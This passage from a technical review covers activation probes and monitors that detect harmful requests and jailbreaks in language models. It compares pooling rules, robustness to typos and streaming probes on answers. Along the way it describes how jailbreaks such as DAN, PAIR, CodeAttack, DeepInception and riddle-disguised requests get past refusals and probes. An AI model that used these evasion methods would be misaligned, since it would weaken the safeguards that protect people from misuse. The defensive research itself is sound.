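All the rules perform similarly on short attacks. On long ones, the mean and ordinary attention miss nearly all of them, while the versions with a plain maximum flag up to 82% of harmless prompts.

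The attention formula explains much of this. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens. For the request to get half of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, each of its tokens needs about 49 times the weight of an ordinary token, so its q · h must be higher by ln 49 ≈ 3.9. In a 900,000-token prompt, each needs about 45,000 times the weight, so its q · h must be higher by 10.7. Training on short prompts does not require a probe to learn such a large gap.

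Kramár and colleagues selected the maximum of rolling attention averages for further work. It applies attention within a window of ten tokens,

v̄(t) = Σ α(j) v(j) / Σ α(j), with j running from t − 9 to t,

where α(j) is a token's attention weight and v(j) its value, and then takes the highest v̄(t) in the prompt. The request's tokens compete for weight only with their neighbours, however long the prompt is, and a single odd token has less influence than under a plain maximum. When the researchers resampled their training runs, this probe beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99% of the time.

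Kramár and colleagues ran an automated search with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite programs and keep the best ones. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the two they selected both resembled the maximum rule. Ordinary attention also did well on long prompts once it was trained on them, although training then took 22 times as much computation. On public datasets where the training and test texts were alike, it was among the best rules.

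The best rule therefore depends on how much longer the prompts in use are than those in training, and on how often harmless prompts contain alarming words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that rules dominated by a few high scores raise false alarms when biologists or chemists use the vocabulary of their field. Their rule averages the scores in every window of 16 tokens and takes the mean of the eight highest averages. They also penalise uneven scores on harmless training examples.

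At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method caught 36% more harmful cases than strong earlier probes on exchanges about biological and chemical weapons that included the model's answers. The gain was much smaller on general high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000. The windows overlap, so a single extreme token can still raise all eight. The rule therefore reduces the influence of an isolated word, but does less to ensure that a high score rests on separate pieces of evidence.

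Another approach is to label smaller pieces of text, so that the labels identify which part of a long example is harmful. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), probes trained on labelled chunks located harmful requests and assistance more accurately than probes trained on one label per session.

### Typos near the end and throughout the prompt

Typos, like long prompts, are a weakness for probes that read a single position. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, which rotated the activation at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average in three models. About ten tokens later, the effect was below 15% of its original size, so a typo matters most when it falls close to the token that the probe reads.

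To measure the effect of small edits, they trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using about 168,000 examples from 29 datasets. They then made an average of 3.3 small edits to each test prompt, mostly near the end, such as a typo in the last word or a full stop instead of a question mark. In a separate test, they put a typo in every second word. The table shows how many percentage points of recall each probe lost at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

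| Probe | Tokens read | Edits near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | End of the user's turn | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear | Mean of the last 16 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network | Mean of all | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention | All | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Maximum, one per head | All | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Pooling almost removes the damage from a few edits in one place, because most of the tokens the probe reads are unaffected. A small neural network at the end of the user's turn lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe there, so the number of tokens read matters here, not the classifier's complexity.

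Typos in every second word affect most of the tokens. A plain average includes all of them, and the network that averages over the whole prompt lost more than the single-token probe did. Attention and the maximum can favour tokens that still carry a clear signal, but they also lost almost four points.

David and colleagues compared the models' responses to malicious prompts with and without typos. In 15 of 294 pairs, the typos turned a refusal into compliance, mostly when every second word had one, while 12 pairs changed towards refusal. The numbers are small, but damage spread over the whole prompt may weaken both the probe and the refusal at once.

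David and colleagues reduced local damage without pooling. They appended about 30 fixed tokens to the user's message, retrained the linear probe to read the last of them, and removed them before the model answered. The edits near the end then lowered the probe's performance by only 0.6 points. However, the probe now reads from fixed text after the request, much like the chat template, where other studies found the model's decision to refuse. David and colleagues didn't test whether the probe's score follows that decision more closely there.

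### Better coverage or independence from refusal

Pooling could make a probe more independent of refusal, because the decision to refuse is most visible in the template tokens and most tokens of a request come before them. Llorente-Saguer's harm direction, pooled over the request's tokens, was at about 73 degrees to the refusal direction, though an angle alone is weak evidence of independence. A probe that also pools over the template tokens lacks this advantage, since its attention can learn to give those tokens most of the weight. This is likely if the model refused nearly all of the harmful training examples.

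Doda's results don't show whether reading every token helps against jailbreaks that bury the request, jailbreaks that suppress the refusal, or both. With a chat template, the prompt's final token is the last template token, where Mishra and colleagues found strong coupling to the model's decision. Either kind of jailbreak could lower the probe's score there, and reading the request's own tokens would help in both cases. Doda also didn't record which jailbreaks the models answered. Mishra and colleagues compared two single positions, so their disagreement statistic, the most direct measure of coupling, isn't available for pooled probes.

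The closest evidence comes from Karne, who tested three pooled probes on requests with softened wording. Two were attention probes, one that included the template and one that left it out. Both caught 22% of the requests that the model answered and 3.2 times that share of the requests it refused. Reading the decision from the template therefore can't be the main reason the attention probe caught refused requests more often. The third probe, a linear classifier applied to the average over the request's tokens, caught only 7% of the answered requests and 5.7 times that share of the refused ones.

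These requests had a median length of 46 tokens, so there was little text to hide the harm in. They were hard to detect because none of their words stated the harm openly. Pooling can recover a clear signal from earlier tokens when the last token has lost it, but it doesn't help when the signal is weak at every token.

The Gemini probes also missed many disguised requests. Kramár and colleagues had a language model turn short cyberattack requests into stories, and used an automatic grader to check that the responses were harmful. The mean of linear scores missed 48% of the stories, ordinary attention 43% and the selected rolling probe 42%. On long attacks, these probes had missed 99%, 88% and 3%, respectively. One version of the rolling probe, which used a plain maximum after training, missed 23% of the stories but flagged 13% of harmless security questions instead of 7%.

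Pooling over the request alone might still be better when the training examples don't separate harm from refusal, but the probe could miss more harmful requests. Of the 71 directly worded requests that Karne's model answered, the attention probe that included the template caught 68% and the one that left it out caught 55%. The two probes also read different layers, so the difference may not be due to the template tokens.

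## Reading the model while it writes its answer

A useful answer to a request for a robbery plan has to contain the plan, however gently the user words the request. A probe that reads the model's activations at the answer's tokens can therefore detect harm even if every token of the request looked harmless. These activations also carry information about the request through attention, so the probe reads the answer in context.

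Reading the request along with the answer helps because attackers disguise answers too. Cunningham and colleagues describe a request written as a riddle about how to capture "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The model replies in the same terms with instructions for making hydrochloric acid, and a classifier that sees only the reply has little evidence that it is harmful. In tests with human attackers, a text classifier that read the request and answer together had 2 serious failures in 226,000 queries. An earlier system that read them separately had 13 in 695,000, about twice the rate.

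The drawback is timing, because by the time the probe fires, the model has already produced some of the answer.

Reading the answer also changes how to measure whether a probe fails independently of the model's refusals. If the model refuses, its answer contains nothing harmful, so a good probe should give it a low score. Comparing the scores of refused and answered requests therefore no longer shows whether the probe follows the model's decision. The share of answered harmful requests that the probe catches is still a valid measure.

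### How the harm reading returns

*HARC* followed successful jailbreaks from the prompt into the answer in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For this, the researchers derived a second pair of directions from the answers:

1. They collected helpful answers to harmless requests, refusals of harmful requests, and harmful answers. To get the harmful answers, they removed the refusal direction while the model was writing.
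2. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer.
3. They subtracted the average for harmless answers from the average for harmful ones to get the answer-side harm direction. Subtracting the average for harmful answers from the average for refusals gave the answer-side refusal direction.

The table shows the results for Llama at layer 27 of 32.

| Attack | Harm reading at the prompt | Refusal reading at the prompt | Both readings in the answer |
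|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (role-play) | High | Low | High |
| PAIR (rewriting) | Below zero | High | High |
| CodeAttack (programming task) | Low | Low | Moderate |

PAIR is the most encouraging case for a second safeguard, because the harm reading was high once the model was writing its answer. The reading recovered less for CodeAttack, possibly because its answers are programs, which look unlike the plain harmful answers used to define the direction.

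According to *HARC*, the refusal reading returns too late, after the model has committed to complying. The measurements fit that account, but they don't test whether an earlier signal would have made the model refuse. They also don't show how many answers a probe would catch. The study plots each attack at the answer token where its signal peaked, and choosing the highest of many readings inflates the result.

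The answer-side harm direction may measure more than harmful content. At layer 27, its cosine with the answer-side refusal direction was 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Suppose the average activations are (0, 0) for harmless answers, (3, 0) for harmful answers and (5, 2) for refusals. The harm direction, from harmless to harmful answers, is then (3, 0), and the refusal direction, from harmful answers to refusals, is (2, 2). Their cosine is 0.71. Along the harm direction, scaled to length 1, harmful answers score 3 and refusals score 5.

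Whenever two directions defined this way have a positive cosine, the average refusal scores higher for harm than the average harmful answer. The reading must therefore partly reflect something other than harm in the answer, such as the harmfulness of the request. This matters little in a second safeguard, because flagging an answer that is already a refusal has almost no downside. But a high reading isn't proof that the answer contains anything dangerous.

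A probe trained on requests may also fail on answers. In Qwen, the harm directions from the prompt and the answer had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27.

### Training harmfulness and refusal to rise together

The researchers behind *HARC* used these findings to design a training method of the same name. For a harmful training request, let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the last request token and the harmfulness direction. Let p_ref be the cosine between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction. The method minimises

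max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref).

A request with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training pushes the refusal reading up. For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive reading. The method applies the same loss to the average of the first 32 answer tokens. Other loss terms train the model to write refusals and keep its behaviour on harmless requests close to the original.

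The researchers rated the harmfulness of responses to four attacks on a scale from 0 to 1. Training lowered the average rating from 0.43 to 0.09 in Llama and from 0.63 to 0.13 in Qwen. The models also refused fewer harmless requests from XSTest. Training helped much less against CodeAttack, lowering the rating from 0.35 to 0.29 in Llama, because CodeAttack's prompts barely activate either direction, leaving little for the training to amplify.

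Applying the loss at both the prompt and the answer didn't clearly reduce attacks more than applying it at only one. On three of the attacks, Llama averaged 0.120 with the prompt loss alone, 0.113 with the answer loss alone and 0.120 with both. The main benefit of using both was that the model refused fewer harmless requests.

This training removes the cases an independent probe is meant to catch, where the model answers a request despite a high harm reading. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 jailbreak attempts, and the harm reading stays high for 30 of the other 50. A probe catches those 30, and 20 attempts get past both safeguards. If training makes the model refuse whenever the harm reading is high, the model refuses those 30 too. The probe's recall on answered requests falls from 60% to zero, but still only 20 attempts get through.

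A system with a less independent probe therefore isn't necessarily less safe, but it loses a backup for changes that break the link between harm and refusal. *HARC* found that someone with access to the weights could undo its protection with about 160 harmful training examples. A probe could still help after such an attack if the harm signal survived, as it mostly did at the last request token in the fine-tuned models that Cao and colleagues tested.

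Some training methods also make it harder to tell which requests a model has answered. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes as a training signal. The trained models selected for study explicitly refused at most 1% of the time. Instead, they changed the subject, appeared to comply but gave no usable instructions, or produced garbled text. If refusals were identified using a list of refusal phrases, most of these replies would be counted as answers.

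### How a streaming probe works

The probe that Cunningham and colleagues trained on Claude Sonnet 4 gives a new score at every token:

1. It joins the activations from all layers at token t into one vector ψ(t) and computes z(t) = w · ψ(t) + b.
2. It smooths the scores, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. In training, it averages the latest 16 scores. In use, it keeps a running average m(t) = (1 − α) m(t − 1) + α z(t), which requires storing only one number.
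3. It converts the smoothed score to a probability with the sigmoid function and flags the exchange as soon as the probability exceeds the threshold.

Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but two exchanges can begin with the same harmless sentences before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared beginning, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

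Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight to the tokens with the highest scores. If z̄(t) is the smoothed score and ℓ(t) the usual penalty for a wrong prediction at token t, the loss is

Σ a(t) ℓ(t), where a(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(u)/τ).

They set τ to 1. Suppose an exchange has three smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 3.

| True label | Plain average of the penalties | Weighted loss |
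|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

The weighted loss barely penalizes the probe for low scores before the harm appears. It heavily penalizes a single confident false alarm, which matters because one flag stops the whole answer. Attacks succeeded most often when the researchers used neither smoothing nor weighting, and least often when they used both.

When the probe and a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 each flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, nearly matching the classifier's rate. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The test counted an attack as stopped if the probe fired at any point in the answer, even if the model had already written something harmful.

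The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also worked better than using either alone. This is good evidence that the probe complements text classifiers, but it doesn't show whether the probe complements refusals.

Anthropic also tested a combined system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe monitored every exchange and sent about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, and the system then averaged the two scores. The system used 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's earlier safeguards. Human attackers made about 198,000 attempts against it and found one serious vulnerability. That result reflects the probe, the text classifier and the model's refusals together, so it doesn't show how much the probe contributed.

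### Probes that carry information forward

A running average reflects only recent scores. In a long session with an AI agent, a command to overwrite a file may be harmful only because of something the user said much earlier. The model's attention can bring that information to the current token, so a probe may not need its own memory.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) tested this on Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. One probe was a small neural network that used only the current token. Another was recurrent, meaning that it kept a summary s(t) of the session and updated it at every token:

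s(t) = (1 − g(t)) s(t − 1) + g(t) c(t).

Here c(t) is new information from the current token, and g(t), between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old summary c(t) replaces. A third probe used learned attention over all the tokens so far.

The researchers divided 6,282 test sessions into short chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and used a language model to label each chunk as harmful or harmless. They set each probe's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions.

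| Probe | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token only | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Recurrent | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Learned attention | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.0% |

The recurrent probe's memory helped mainly with locating harm within a session. This probe caught ten percentage points more harmful chunks than the current-token probe, but only 1.4 points more harmful sessions. Both gaps were larger when thresholds were set to flag 1% of harmless sessions. The recurrent probe then caught 65.0% of harmful chunks and 80.2% of harmful sessions, compared with 50.3% and 75.7% for the current-token probe.

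The attention probe also carried information forward, but it ranked chunks less accurately than the current-token probe. This may be because its weighted average always includes old tokens, so an early harmful request can keep the score high, whereas the recurrent probe can overwrite its summary.

Even so, the recurrent probe flagged 21% of the chunks labeled harmless in harmful sessions, compared with 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless sessions. When the researchers read the flagged chunks, many appeared to contain harm that the labels had missed. The probe could also be continuing to flag text after a harmful request, including while the model refuses.

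Alerts often came late. The recurrent probe first fired before the first harmful chunk in 10% of the 2,828 harmful sessions, during it in 56% and after it in 28%. It never fired in the remaining 6%.

An operator can keep a user from seeing unchecked text by holding back each token until the probe has scored it. In a test of this method with 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on the same processors as the model increased the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a separate processor limited the loss of output speed to 0.6%. An agent could still run a harmful command before the score arrives, so the system would have to hold back commands too.

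### Other ways to monitor an answer

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tracked activations as four open models answered jailbreak prompts. The activations often overlapped with those for harmless requests at the end of the prompt, then drifted towards the region for plainly harmful requests during the answer. Vicuna-7B crossed the detection threshold almost immediately, while Llama-2-7B took more than 37 tokens.

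Their detector, TrajGuard, needs no training beyond measuring the average and spread of activations for harmful and harmless requests. At each answer token, in eight selected layers, it computes

risk = distance from the harmless group − distance from the harmful group,

where the distances take each group's spread into account. It smooths the result over layers and tokens. If the risk exceeds the threshold at three tokens in a row, the system pauses the answer and asks a judge, which is a language model, whether the text so far is unsafe.

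The next table gives averages over 12 kinds of attack. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Attacks that succeed with no defence | Attacks that succeed with TrajGuard | Successful attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 2% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 4% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 10% | 87% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 5% | 93% |

For most attacks, TrajGuard stopped the answer after about 18 to 33 tokens. For DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested stories, it needed about 86 tokens, enough for several sentences.

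These results depend heavily on the judge. Without it, TrajGuard raised the false-alarm rate on harmless requests by 18.4 percentage points instead of 1.0. The protected model served as the judge, so a jailbreak that works on the model may also work on the judge.

One experiment suggests that this happened. The researchers replaced the judge with a text classifier they had trained on similar attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate fell from 14% to 2% for DeepInception and from 14% to 6% for requests written in cipher. Only the judge had changed, so the original judge had probably cleared some harmful answers that the activations had correctly flagged.

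The model's own predictions can also reveal harm partway through an answer. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a warning after a harmful answer. Their method, SafeProbing, pauses generation at randomly chosen tokens, appends "Note that this is" to the text so far, and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical".

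In Qwen2.5-7B, checking during the answer separated harmful from harmless text better than checking once at the end. The signal was strongest just after the harmful passage and then faded, which is a reason to monitor continuously. The full SafeProbing method stopped 98% of jailbreak attempts on Mistral-7B, which resisted only 12% by itself, so the method doesn't need a model that refuses reliably. However, it reads word probabilities from a fine-tuned copy of the model, so it isn't a probe in the usual sense and needs more computation.

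A monitor might use the refusal signal that returns too late to stop the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reads refusal signals that persist inside the model while it writes a harmful answer, and reports that this still works against jailbreaks made by fine-tuning. A probe can therefore complement the model's refusals without being independent of its refusal mechanism, as long as it detects a signal that the model fails to act on.

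Timing is less of a problem in diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over several steps. A detector can read activations at the answer's positions before any words exist there. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) finds that these activations and those at the prompt carry complementary information about safety. Its metric also suits a detector used as a second safeguard, because it counts only harmful requests that the detector misses and the model answers.

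### Evidence from attacks that got past the model

None of these studies computes the disagreement statistic Π for answer tokens. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) can no longer serve as direct evidence that a probe on the first few answer tokens catches attacks that defences at the prompt miss. In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results, including those for the probe, unsupported.

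Mitra's theoretical argument doesn't depend on those experiments. A defence that acts only when activations at one layer leave a harmless reference region can't stop an attack that keeps the activations inside that region. This also applies to defences that check every answer token, so reading later doesn't help unless the activations change.

The best evidence comes from the cyber misuse study. Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, made 15,507 attempts to get Beam to help with 88 harmful goals, and 1,282 succeeded. The researchers replayed the successful attacks through the recurrent probe, with its threshold set to flag 5% of harmless validation sessions.

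| When the probe first fired | Successful attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 1,171 | 91.3% |
| During the answer | 24 | 1.9% |
| Never | 87 | 6.8% |

The probe caught 93% of the attacks that Beam had failed to stop, nearly all of them before the answer began. Reading the answer caught another 24, or 22% of the 111 attacks the probe had missed at the prompt.

In Karne's tests, probes that read the prompt caught only about a fifth of the softly worded requests that Gemma answered. The cyber misuse probe had the advantages of covering one kind of harm and training on about a million labelled chunks, including many from simulated attacks and some supplied by Gray Swan. Its threshold also allowed more false alarms, although it flagged only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. The comparison suggests that training data can matter more than whether a probe reads the prompt or the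 answer, but no experiment has varied the two separately.

The 93% measures the probe's recall on answered requests, not whether it fails independently of Beam's refusals. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* doesn't report how often the probe flagged the roughly 14,000 failed attempts, so we can't tell whether it did better or worse on those than on the successful ones. Shade also received no feedback from the probe, so it couldn't adapt to it. Even so, for 16 of the 88 goals, Shade had at least one success that the probe never flagged.
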